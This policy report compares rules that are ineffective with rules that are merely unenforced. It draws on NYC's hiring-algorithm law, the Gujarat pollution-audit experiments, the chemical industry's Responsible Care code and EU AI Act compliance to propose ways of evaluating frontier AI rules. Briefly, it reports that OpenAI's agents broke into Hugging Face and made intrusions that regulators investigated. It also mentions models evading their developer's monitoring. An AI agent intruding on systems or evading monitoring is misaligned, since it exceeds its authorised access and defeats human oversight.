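The Comptroller sometimes follows up on its audits. In 2023 the office audited how city agencies govern their own use of AI, and City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that three years later the city had only partly carried out the recommendations. A second audit of Local Law 144 would also be useful, because the ten accepted recommendations may not have been fully carried out.

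### Enforcement in 2026

The department has changed much since the audited period. Its new commissioner, Samuel Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has a reputation for aggressive enforcement. In May, Levine (2026) reported in *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* that the department was authorised to employ 561 people, more than ever before, but had filled only 409 of the posts. WilmerHale describes a new research and analytics division and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws in a speech on AI in the autumn.

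Signs of enforcement under Local Law 144 itself are harder to find. In testimony in May, Levine listed settlements and lawsuits involving delivery apps, fast-food franchises, a storage company and several employment agencies, but none under this law. The list may not have been complete. Levine also said that the new posts for the coming year were for carrying out major new laws, which suggests that a law from 2021 may have to wait. In August, Cunningham and Witt still described "quiet enforcement activity" and discussed what might happen if the city adopted the audit's recommendations.

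By August 2026, DCWP's web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* listed three failures that people can report, so the city may have kept its promise to make complaining easier. But the only public meetings listed on the page were from May 2023, and it still carried a notice that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023.

If the department starts to fine employers in 2027, the number of published audits may well rise. It will be hard to tell how much of the rise is due to the reforms, because the audit, the new commissioner and the larger budget all arrived within about six months. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how algorithmic and automated hiring tools affect employees. If that study records how employers use such tools, it could help show how many of them the hiring-algorithm law covers.

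### From many employers to a few AI developers

A law on frontier AI avoids one of New York's problems. The companies that train the largest models are well known, so if one of them publishes no safety framework, outsiders can usually tell that it should have. It is harder to tell whether the law covers a particular model or event. For example, a developer's silence about incidents is also null compliance, because the company decides whether an event meets the legal definition.

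New York City can't inspect every employer, but there are so few leading AI developers that a state could examine all of them every year without waiting for complaints. Each inspection would take much longer, though. With only ten developers, a policy change at one company would also move the compliance rate by ten percentage points, so researchers studying such a law would have to rely more on internal records and on the timing of each company's decisions.

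AI developers also have fewer excuses than employers for failing to give inspectors information. Most employers rent their hiring software from vendors, and Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor can usually access the system's inner workings and training data. An AI developer has its own models and test results, so an inspector who can't see them has been denied access by the company or under the law.

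The shortage of expertise seems likely to recur, and to be worse, in enforcing AI safety commitments. New York gave a technical law to an agency that by its own account understood neither AI nor discrimination, and the agency missed problems that the Comptroller's auditors found in the same companies' published audits. It is much harder to determine whether a model can work alone for long periods, or has evaded its developer's monitoring, than whether a bias audit used the right data.

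The Comptroller's method would work for AI developers even though there are few of them. A state auditor could independently check the frameworks and model reports that an enforcement office had already reviewed, then publish both sets of findings duty by duty. Ten companies with 20 duties each would give 200 comparisons. If the auditor found many more breaches than the office had, the office's monitoring would be the first thing to fix. If the two disagreed mainly about what the duties meant, the wording of the duties would need revising.

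Legislators could also reduce null compliance directly by requiring companies to state whether the law applies. Each year, an employer would have to declare which hiring tools it uses and why it thinks the law does or doesn't cover them. An AI developer would do the same for each new model and each serious incident. Failing to file a statement would then be a breach in itself. Companies could still make false or self-serving statements, but an inspector would have a specific claim to check.

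## Evidence from pollution control, where monitoring changed and the rule did not

The Comptroller's auditors found what New York City had missed, but not what employers would have done if the city had caught them. To learn that, someone has to improve the checks on some companies while keeping the rule the same for all of them. Four economists did this twice with factories in Gujarat, India, where the pollution limits are based on national laws from the 1970s and 1980s.

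### Auditors whom the plants no longer paid

Gujarat's pollution board regulates about 20,000 industrial plants. Since 1996, those with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who is supposed to visit three times and measure what comes out of the chimneys and drains. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements. Industry had sued to end the scheme, arguing that the board never followed up on the reports.

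*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the board, that changed this arrangement at about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, chosen at random, and left it in place at the rest. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the first group, so the plant could no longer pick a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later. In the second year, auditors earned more the closer their readings were to the colleges'.

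Rechecking one reading in five is a stronger deterrent than it sounds, because the risk grows with each plant where an auditor invents figures. An auditor who does this at one plant has an 80% chance of avoiding a recheck. If each plant faces a separate 20% chance, doing it at ten plants lowers the chance of avoiding any recheck to about 11%.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also took readings at some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported soot and dust within the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre at 93% of these plants, and at between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of them. The colleges found levels above the limit at 59% of the plants. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

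Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants that weren't paying them, so better auditors can't explain the drop.

Pollution also seems to have fallen, which honest reports alone would not guarantee. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants with the new system than at the comparison plants. The 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.4, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Water pollution accounts for most of the difference. The estimate also depends heavily on a few extremely dirty comparison plants, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts it to 0.11. The researchers argue against capping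 because those plants had long records of violations and other samples from them were also far above average.

By a tentative estimate, the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

### The same limit, unenforced for some plants and too lightly penalised for others

Pollution fell after the board became more likely to receive true readings, though the limits and legal penalties stayed the same. This matches the earlier table's prediction for an unmonitored rule. The fall would be hard to explain if the limits had required nothing new or if no penalty could have changed the plants' behavior.

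But the share of readings within the limit hardly changed, from 57% under the old system to about 60% under the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The fall in pollution seems to have come from roughly the dirtiest fifth of readings, many of which were still over the limit afterwards.

A likely explanation is how the board responded to violations. When it acted on a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its power less than 10% of the time, and usually sent a letter or a citation instead. When it acted on a reading more than ten times the limit, it used those harsher measures more than 70% of the time. A truthful audit was therefore a serious threat mainly to very dirty plants.

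The limit counts as unenforced for the dirtiest plants, because the penalty was heavy enough and only the information was missing. For plants just over the limit, the effective penalty was too light, and better information didn't help. Anyone who evaluated the reform by counting compliant readings, as a compliance tracker would, would have concluded that it failed.

Plants might also have cleaned up because they disliked being watched, even if there had been no limit. The experiment had no plants with auditors but no limit, so it can't rule this out directly. But it would be odd if that discomfort mainly affected the plants that faced closure. The economists' other experiment also suggests that extra visits do little by themselves.

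### Twice as many inspections

The board also sends its own inspectors to plants. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports the other experiment, which doubled the rate of inspection at some plants and required the extra visits to go to plants at random. It covered 960 plants, including all 473 from the audit experiment, and half of the 960 got extra inspections. The researchers randomized the audit change and the extra inspections separately, and they measured the effect of the audits on pollution only at plants without extra inspections.

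In the year before, the plants had averaged about 1.2 inspections, 0.2 citations and 0.08 closure orders each, according to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues' *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018). By one estimate in the supplement, doubling the visits reduced average pollution by only 0.016 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. The share of readings within the limit rose by about 2.5 percentage points from 59.5%, but the standard error was almost as large as the rise.

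The extra visits, which were random, turned up fewer extreme violators than the visits the board chose for itself, and the board reserves severe punishment for extreme violators. Head office was no more lenient about what the extra visits found. The officials who decided on penalties weren't told which plants were in the experiment, and the data show no sign that they treated the two groups differently after similar findings.

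When the board chooses which plants to inspect, it concentrates its visits heavily. Half of the plants get less than one inspection a year, while those it expects to be dirtiest may get ten. Duflo and colleagues modeled these choices and estimated, from a simulation rather than a direct comparison, that inspections chosen by the board reduce pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. Targeting helps because it can find more of the worst polluters. Suppose that one plant in ten is an extreme violator. A hundred random visits will find about ten of them, but if three in ten of the plants the board chooses are extreme violators, a hundred visits will find 30.

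The board's hunches weren't very good either. The researchers describe its information about pollution as poor, and conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions. The audit reform improved monitoring by giving the board more truthful readings from plants it might never have thought of visiting, including some of the worst polluters.

The two results aren't perfectly comparable. The audited plants were mostly textile factories with a lot of waste water, and the audit reform changed four things at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Reported pollution did jump when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. But the same board enforced the same limits in both cases. The audit experiment shows that it would have been a mistake to conclude from the inspection experiment alone that the limits were ineffective, even though monitoring had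 doubled and conduct had barely changed. Before concluding that a rule itself is ineffective, an evaluator has to ask whether the extra checks were likely to find the breaches that carry a serious penalty.

Shortly before the final survey, the researchers also sent some plants a letter reminding them of their duty to meet the limits. The letter had no significant effect on pollution or compliance. One letter is a weak test of the managerial school's ideas about clarity and help, but the result suggests that forgetting the limits was not why plants exceeded them.

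Pande and Ryan (2023), two of the four economists, describe India's environmental regulation as costly and inefficient, with "large, infrequent penalties", in a lecture that draws on both experiments. Closing a factory is so drastic that officials do it only in the worst cases. The threat of closure therefore gave a plant at 1.3 times the limit no reason to improve, whereas a fine that rose with each unit of pollution would give it one.

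Better measurement doesn't enforce a rule if nobody acts on the readings. India has since fitted many plants with continuous meters that alert the authorities and the company when a reading is high. Down To Earth's *New systems, old habits* reports that companies mostly leave these alerts unread and the authorities don't follow up. Some of the data are also fudged.

### A chemical industry code without penalties

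Gujarat's limits are law, whereas AI companies write their own safety frameworks. A closer parallel to those frameworks is Responsible Care, a code that the US chemical industry's trade association created in October 1989. Public opinion of the industry had been falling, and a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Most people outside a plant's immediate neighbourhood didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful company could do little on its own to repair its reputation.

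The association required all its members, about 180 companies, to adopt the code. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), explain that the code's more than 100 management practices set standards for companies' actions but not their results. A company had to work on "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", for example, but chose its own target, and could arguably comply by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress once a year. Its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to verify it. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a member for falling short, partly because competition law limits how far rivals may punish one another.

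Some scholars expected polluters to join such a code to deflect criticism and then do nothing. Others thought shame, shared values and the exchange of know-how would improve members' conduct without formal penalties. Executives did have to face their peers in closed meetings where a lagging company's record could come up.

Testing whether the code works is difficult because companies choose whether to join. Members could look worse than non-members because dirty companies joined to hide among clean ones, or better because conscientious companies joined, whatever the code's effect. King and Lenox first studied which companies joined and then compared how members and non-members changed over time, which removes any constant difference between them. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that the analysis also allowed for plant size and product. The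 industry was getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production, but members were improving more slowly than non-members. An evaluator who looked only at members would have seen pollution fall and probably credited the code.

Comparing changes still doesn't help if the companies that joined were those that expected to find improvement hardest. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to address this with instrumental variables, using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. An instrumental variable makes a company more likely to join but doesn't otherwise affect a plant's pollution. They used, among other things, the characteristics of the company's other plants. For example, a company might join because of its large factories in one state, and its small factory elsewhere would then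 enter the programme for reasons unconnected with that factory. The method fails if the other plants affect the small one by another route, such as a company-wide environmental policy.

The two studies used different methods and came to similar conclusions. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) classify both studies as finding the programme counter-productive, but add that other researchers argue "with equal conviction" that voluntary programmes reduce pollution.

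King and Lenox describe membership as a possible smoke screen, which could explain how a promise to pollute less leads to more pollution. Membership makes companies look alike from outside and gives members something to point to after an accident. In the deterrence condition, the reputational benefit *b* should go to companies that comply. If customers and the public can't tell who complies, they give it to everyone who signs, and a company that used to earn goodwill by being visibly cleaner has less reason to stay cleaner. A safety framework could give an AI company similar cover if journalists and customers take its publication as proof of careful conduct.

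The code may have worked better where companies had their own reasons to follow it. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied the same programme's effect on safety in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* and reached a more favourable result. Accidents cost the US chemical industry $3 billion to $5 billion a year, and a company bears much of the cost of its own accidents, while most of the harm from its pollution falls on its neighbours. If that explains the difference, AI companies might keep promises to protect their model weights, which are valuable to them, more reliably than promises to limit risks that fall mainly on other people.

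These comparisons of members with non-members do not show whether the code was ineffective or unenforced, because its text was vague and it had no inspectors.

In 2005 the association began to require certification by an independent third party. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* uses this change to study accidents at 1,460 facilities between 1995 and 2010. It uses a difference-in-differences design, comparing members' facilities with similar ones outside the programme before and after certification, and instrumental variables based on a company's other plants. This is a better test of monitoring than the earlier studies, because members had already joined and the change was in who checked them. However, by 2002 the association had also replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a security programme. Unlike in Gujarat's experiments, any change in accidents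 after 2005 could therefore be partly due to new requirements.

King came to favour outside checks, writing in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that more successful programmes often have third parties check compliance. He adds that effective programmes also rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline members. This fits the evidence from Gujarat, where honest audits had the most effect on plants that risked a serious penalty.

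### Which AI duties resemble a metered limit

The Gujarat audits could be rechecked only because a second technician could put the same instrument in the same chimney and compare the result with a fixed number. Compliance with some AI duties can be rechecked in a similar way.

| AI duty | What a second tester could do | Resemblance to a pollution limit |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's former limit on how often a model may lie in a standard test | Run the test again | Close, but xAI decided which models it covered |
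| OpenAI's mechanism to stop a research model within 35 seconds | Give the order and time it | Close, given access |
| Anthropic's requirement that two people approve access to model weights | Compare the access logs with the approvals | Fairly close, if the logs are complete |
| California's 15-day deadline for reporting a critical incident | Count the days since the company discovered it | Partial, because the company's records supply the starting date |
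| OpenAI's duties for a model with "Critical" hacking ability | Repeat the tests, then judge whether the results meet the definition | Partial |
| A promise to keep risk "acceptable" or to advance safety research | Nothing definite | None; closer to Responsible Care |

In one way, an AI model is easier to recheck than a chimney, because the developer can keep an exact copy of the model it tested. A chimney's emissions vary from day to day, so an honest audit and an honest recheck will often disagree. Repeating a sample of a company's tests on the saved copy of its model would quickly expose invented results.

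It would be less effective at exposing half-hearted tests. In Gujarat the auditors and the colleges used the same equipment and standard procedures, but the result of a test for dangerous abilities depends partly on how hard the testers try, what tools they give the model and how long they let it work. If a second team finds an ability that the first one missed, the first may have been dishonest, or just less skilled. An evaluator who earns a bonus for matching the second team's results, as the auditors did, might also learn to copy that team's weaknesses.

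The finding about who pays the auditor seems likely to apply to AI. Auditors changed their reports when plants stopped choosing and paying them, and AI companies that hire their own evaluators create the same conflict of interest. Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market in which the audited party doesn't hire the auditor directly. They suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when a client's business takes a long time to learn. That would suit AI, because evaluators have to understand a company's internal systems before they can say much about them. Random assignment would be harder, because Gujarat had 42 audit firms to draw on in the first year and far fewer teams can test a frontier model for catastrophic risks.

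The sanctions are also different. About 10% of the plants in the audit experiment had lost their water or power at least once in the year before it began, so plant owners knew that the board was willing to act on bad news. AI companies have little experience of being sanctioned in this way. California has announced no penalty under SB 53, and the maximum is small compared with the cost of delaying a major model. Independent audits of AI companies might therefore make their reports much more honest but change their conduct very little, as happened at the plants that were only slightly over the limit.

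Researchers in Gujarat could also measure the harm directly. They sampled the plants' waste water and smoke at the end of the study, so they knew that the reform had reduced pollution as well as false reports. The catastrophes that AI safety rules are meant to prevent may never happen, with or without the rules. A recheck can establish that a company ran its tests honestly and installed its safeguards, but no one can measure how much the risk has fallen as a result. Researchers studying frontier AI also have only a handful of companies to compare, far fewer than the hundreds of plants in Gujarat.

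## Natural experiments that AI rules make possible

Governments are unlikely to assign safety rules to AI companies at random, as the economists in Gujarat did with auditors and inspections, but researchers can instead use differences in how the rules apply. Legislators have started AI rules on different dates, exempted smaller companies and older models, and in one case imposed a duty a year before anyone could enforce it. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a causal estimate of what any frontier AI rule changed, so most of this section describes studies that researchers could still do.

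### Two differences and a third

Suppose a law requires companies to publish a safety report on each new model, and a researcher measures the average number of days between a model's release and its report.

| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies the law covers | 40 days | 15 days | −25 |
| Companies it doesn't cover | 50 days | 42 days | −8 |

The difference-in-differences estimate is

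(15 − 40) − (42 − 50) = −25 + 8 = −17 days

The companies the law didn't cover sped up by eight days, so the law's estimated effect is only 17 of the 25 days. This assumes that without the law, the covered companies would also have sped up by eight days, even if they started from a different level. Nobody can test that directly, but a researcher can check whether the two groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years.

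The average delay in publishing reports excludes companies that never publish one, which makes their group look faster than it is. Measuring the share of models with a report within 30 days avoids this problem. Companies can also shorten the delay by publishing less detailed reports, so researchers have to check what the reports contain as well as when they were published.

If the duty and its enforcement start on the same day, either could have caused the 17-day difference. Isolating the effect of monitoring requires a third difference. Suppose that two years later the state sends auditors to check the reports on language models but not those on video models, although the law requires both.

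| | Before the audits | After the audits | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered companies, language models | 15 days | 5 days | −10 |
| Covered companies, video models | 20 days | 17 days | −3 |
| Other companies, language models | 42 days | 39 days | −3 |
| Other companies, video models | 45 days | 43 days | −2 |

At the covered companies, the audited reports sped up by seven days more than the unaudited ones. At the other companies, reports on language models sped up by one day more than reports on video models. The estimate for the audits is therefore

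[−10 − (−3)] − [−3 − (−2)] = −7 + 1 = −6 days

The third difference removes the effects of anything that sped up all the reports at covered companies, such as larger safety teams, and of any industry-wide shift that favoured language models. It fails if companies move staff from the unaudited reports to the audited ones. That would delay the video reports and make the audits look more effective than they were.

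### Europe's year without enforcement

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models to publish a summary of each model's training content, using an official template. The Commission's AI Office could not enforce this requirement until 2 August 2026. An amending law postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or later, but the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that enforcement for general-purpose models began on schedule.

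Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The template is only six pages long, so a company would be unlikely to risk the fine just to avoid filling it in, although an honest summary might help copyright owners to sue. If companies had ignored the duty even after August 2026, the reason would probably not have been that the fine was too small.

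For months, the largest companies ignored the duty to publish a summary of their training data. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), by the advocacy group Open Future, found in December 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released major models since the duty began and had published only a few sentences about the training data for each. All three had signed the EU's code of practice, which includes the same duty. Open Future suggested that they were buying time until enforcement began. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, could find only five summaries, none from a major company.

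Some time before August, the blogger Maynard counted eleven models with training-data summaries (*What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*). Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had filed summaries, but Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had not. Those three had filed theirs by 7 August, when AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). At that point, the lab found only one Chinese company with a summary. Its running tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since added DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance, and lists 80 summaries in all.

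This looks like an unenforced rule that began to work once somebody could enforce it. The duty's wording was the same in December as in August, and companies that had not complied for most of a year did so within weeks of the enforcement date. Many of the summaries are poor, however. In August the lab mostly gave them a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness.

The number of summaries doubled, but the share of models with one stayed about the same, because companies kept releasing models and the lab kept looking. In August the lab had found 39 summaries and thought about 20 other models lacked one that the law required, which puts the share at 66% (39 of 59). The later figures are 80 found and 46 missing, or 63%. Both later counts are uncertain. The 80 include Microsoft's Phi-1 and Phi-2, which date from 2023 and don't need a summary until August 2027. The 46 include no models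 from Alibaba, although the lab had named it in August among the Chinese companies without summaries.

The tracker has summaries for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and later models, but not for six earlier ones, from Opus 4.1 to Sonnet 4.6, that the lab believes the law covers. Anthropic may think the duty doesn't apply to the earlier models, or it may have expected the AI Office to look at its newest models first.

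A much broader search found hardly any reaction to the Act. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) collected more than 4.2 million description pages from Hugging Face in September 2026, and only 1,394 (0.033%) mentioned the Act in a relevant way. Most of these mentions were short statements about who was responsible for compliance. But many models on the site come from hobbyists and researchers who have few duties under the Act, and the study has no earlier count for comparison.

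### All four outcomes from one timetable

None of these counts has a comparison group, but the Act supplies one. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before 2 August 2025. For one year, the timetable makes it possible to observe the share of models with a summary under all four combinations of rule and scrutiny that a diagnosis needs, including scrutiny without a rule, which is usually the hardest to observe.

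| | August 2025 to August 2026: no enforcement | August 2026 to August 2027: enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Models from before August 2025: no duty yet | Y(0,0) | Y(0,1) |
| Models released since: duty in force | Y(1,0) | Y(1,1) |

The change in the share for newer models minus the change for older models should be zero if the rule is ineffective and positive if it was merely unenforced. For example, if the share rises from 10% to 65% for newer models and from 2% to 12% for older ones, the estimate is 55 − 10 = 45 percentage points.

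The design works only if, without enforcement, the shares for older and newer models would have changed by the same amount. That is doubtful for a 2023 model that hardly anyone uses now, so a better study would compare models released within a few months of August 2025. Companies could have rushed releases out before the cut-off to get two more years to comply, but OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after it, which suggests that the date didn't matter much to OpenAI.

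Microsoft's summaries for its old Phi models pose another difficulty. If Microsoft published them because regulators were now watching, they belong in Y(0,1) and the researcher is right to subtract them. But if Microsoft was preparing for 2027, subtracting them understates the effect of enforcement.

Other events happened around the same date. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) notes that the new powers took effect days after the news. A separate California law on training data had already led OpenAI and Anthropic to publish general descriptions in January, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). A company that had written one description could write the second with less work. Neither event would easily explain a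 rise in summaries for newer models only, so the older models are a good comparison.

It is also unclear when monitoring began. The AI Office gained its powers on 2 August but sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by October the Office was making inquiries at OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' intrusions, and that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered them. A change in early August is therefore a response to the threat of checks. The effect of the checks themselves can appear only later, and may differ between the companies under investigation and the rest.

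### Audits in Illinois

Illinois will provide a second case in which a duty begins before the check on it. Its frontier AI law takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The same companies will therefore be subject to the law for a year before audits are required.

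Simply comparing 2028 with 2027 would mix the effect of the audits with the effects of everything else that changed. The law covers all the large developers at once, so there will be no similar unaudited company to use as a comparison. A researcher could instead compare the change in duties that auditors check with the change in duties that they don't check at the same company. Smaller developers could supply the third difference, as in the example of language and video models.

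Compliance in 2027 will be hard to measure because auditors, who are best placed to measure it, won't have started yet. Researchers could avoid this problem by using an outcome that anyone can see, such as the delay before a company publishes a safety report. Auditors could also review the company's 2027 records during their first visit and score both years by the same method.

Audits, like fines, give companies a reason to promise less, which could raise their compliance without changing their conduct. The comparison should therefore include only commitments whose wording didn't change between the two years. If companies choose and pay their own auditors, as the Gujarat plants did under the old system, a finding of no change would be little evidence about the rule's effect.

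### New York a year after California

When states adopt similar laws in different years, researchers can compare companies in the early states with companies that the later laws haven't reached yet. This standard design won't work for New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after California's SB 53. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert, explains that New York adopted California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. Nearly every company the RAISE Act covers will therefore already have had similar duties under SB 53 for a year.

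The deadline for reporting a critical safety incident does change, from 15 days in California to 72 hours in New York. A narrower study could therefore test whether the same companies report incidents faster from January. According to IRMI, which publishes guidance on insurance and risk, a New York report must include the date of the incident, so an official could calculate the delay for each report.

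California can't serve as the comparison, because a company that has to tell New York within three days will probably send California the same report on the same day, so New York's law would shorten the delay in both states. Incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury would make a better comparison. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives New York's limit for those as 24 hours, the same as California's. If reports of other incidents speed up in 2027 and reports of these emergencies don't, the new deadline is a likely cause. However, such emergencies should be very rare, which makes the comparison harder to carry out.

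The average reporting time could also fall while reporting gets worse. With only three days to decide, a company might treat more borderline events as not reportable, so a study should count the reports as well as time them. Outsiders may not be able to do either for a while, because California's reports are confidential and New York's regulator won't publish its first annual report until 2028.

The penalties differ a little too. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. An earlier version set them at $10 million and $30 million. A study of that version could have shown the effect of a much larger fine, but the effect of the remaining difference is probably too small to detect.

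### Companies near a size threshold

Both states reserve their heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that earned $510 million is much like one that earned $490 million, so a difference in their conduct could reasonably be due to the law. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. It estimates how much conduct changes at the threshold, assuming that nothing else changes abruptly there and that companies can't choose which side they fall on.

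California's SB 53 gives AI developers the same duty to report critical incidents whatever their revenue, but sets a fine only for those with more than $500 million a year. A jump in reporting at that threshold would suggest that smaller companies report less because they face no fine, not because the duty is badly written.

A discontinuity design needs many companies close to the revenue threshold. But few companies train models with more than 10^26 operations, and those that do tend to earn either far more than $500 million or far less. A company near the threshold can also delay some invoices until January to gain another year under the lighter rules.

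A more practical study would follow one fast-growing developer as its revenue crosses the $500 million threshold. If that happens during 2026, the heavier duties start in January 2027, and a researcher can compare the company's conduct in 2026 and 2027. But a company that doubles in size also hires lawyers, wins cautious corporate customers and attracts more press attention, and any of these might improve its reports.

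Thresholds that apply to models instead of companies offer more natural experiments. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations automatically counts as posing "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, so one developer may have models on both sides of the threshold. However, companies seldom publish how much computing they used, and they can plan a training run to stop just short of the threshold. A cluster of models slightly below it would suggest that they do. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found a developer that claimed an exemption because a model fell below 10^23 operations, a figure that comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines, not the Act.

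### Do agreements constrain companies or screen them?

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments and others did not, and the EU's code of practice also divides companies into signers and non-signers. The data for comparing the two groups already exist, but the comparison could mislead because companies may sign what they already intend to do.

Political scientists have debated this problem in the study of treaties. States that sign Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) studied up to 133 member states from 1967 to 1997. Signatories imposed restrictions in 26% of the years observed, compared with 76% for non-signatories. An earlier study by Beth Simmons controlled for measurable differences between the two groups, such as economic growth and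 reserves, and still found that signing made restrictions up to 27% less likely.

The timing suggests that the treaty had little effect. Among states that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% about four years before they signed. In those four years, their behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of states that had already signed. The IMF generally urged a country to sign only after it had removed its restrictions. Von Stein argues that the agreement mostly screened for states willing to comply and did little to constrain them. If so, it was an ineffective rule in this report's terms, despite its excellent compliance record.

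Von Stein also tried to allow for reasons for signing that nobody can measure, such as a government's commitment to open markets. Von Stein estimated who signs, how signatories behave and how other states behave, while allowing the unmeasured causes of signing to be related to the unmeasured causes of restrictions. Among the signatories the two were strongly related, and whatever unmeasured factors made a state more likely to sign also made it less likely to impose restrictions. Accounting for this removed most of the treaty's apparent effect.

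States might instead have removed their restrictions early because they were about to sign and wanted to begin with a good reputation, in which case the treaty was partly responsible for the change. Von Stein doubts this, partly because restrictions became more common again a couple of years after signing. Long before signing was in prospect, states that eventually signed had also behaved differently from those that never did.

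Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both screen and constrain, so evidence of screening doesn't rule out an effect. They also objected that von Stein's method relies on strong assumptions about how the unmeasured factors are distributed. Both points seem fair. The timing shows that simply comparing signatories with other states exaggerates the treaty's effect, but it can't show that the effect was zero.

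The same test would be easy to run on AI companies. A researcher would line up each company's conduct by months before or after it signed, and see when that conduct changed. Anthropic published its safety framework eight months before Seoul, so the Seoul promise to publish one can't have caused that publication.

Signing the EU's code neither identified the companies willing to publish training summaries nor made them publish. When Maynard counted, Mistral had signed but had no summary, while Meta, which refused to sign in July 2025, already had one. The approaching start of enforcement seems to have mattered more than signing.

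### How little a dozen companies can prove

Every one of these designs has to work with very few companies. Suppose a government did choose by lot which three of six companies a rule would cover. It could pick the three in 20 ways, all equally likely. If the rule had no effect and some companies happened to improve more than others, the three covered companies would still be the three that improved most in one draw out of 20. That is the best possible result for the rule, so the one-sided p-value (the probability of a result at least as favourable as the one observed if the rule has no effect) cannot be lower than 1 in 20, or 5%.

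| Companies covered | Possible draws | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 6 | 17% |
| 3 of 6 | 20 | 5% |
| 4 of 12 | 495 | 0.2% |
| 12 of 12 | 1 | 100% |

With four of twelve companies covered, the lowest possible p-value is 1 in 495, which would be strong evidence, but results are seldom perfect. If one of the three covered companies in the smaller group improves slightly less than the best uncovered one, the p-value based on their ranking doubles to 10%. Testing ten models from each company would make the ranking more reliable, but it wouldn't lower the minimum p-value, because there would still be only 20 ways to choose which three companies are covered. When a law covers every developer, as in the last row, no comparison between companies is possible.

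These figures also assume that a lottery decides which companies a law covers, which no legislature has done. Laws cover the companies with the most revenue and computing power, which also have the largest safety teams and get the most press attention. If these companies improve more than small ones do, their size may be the reason. The calculation is therefore a best case for what the real comparisons can show.

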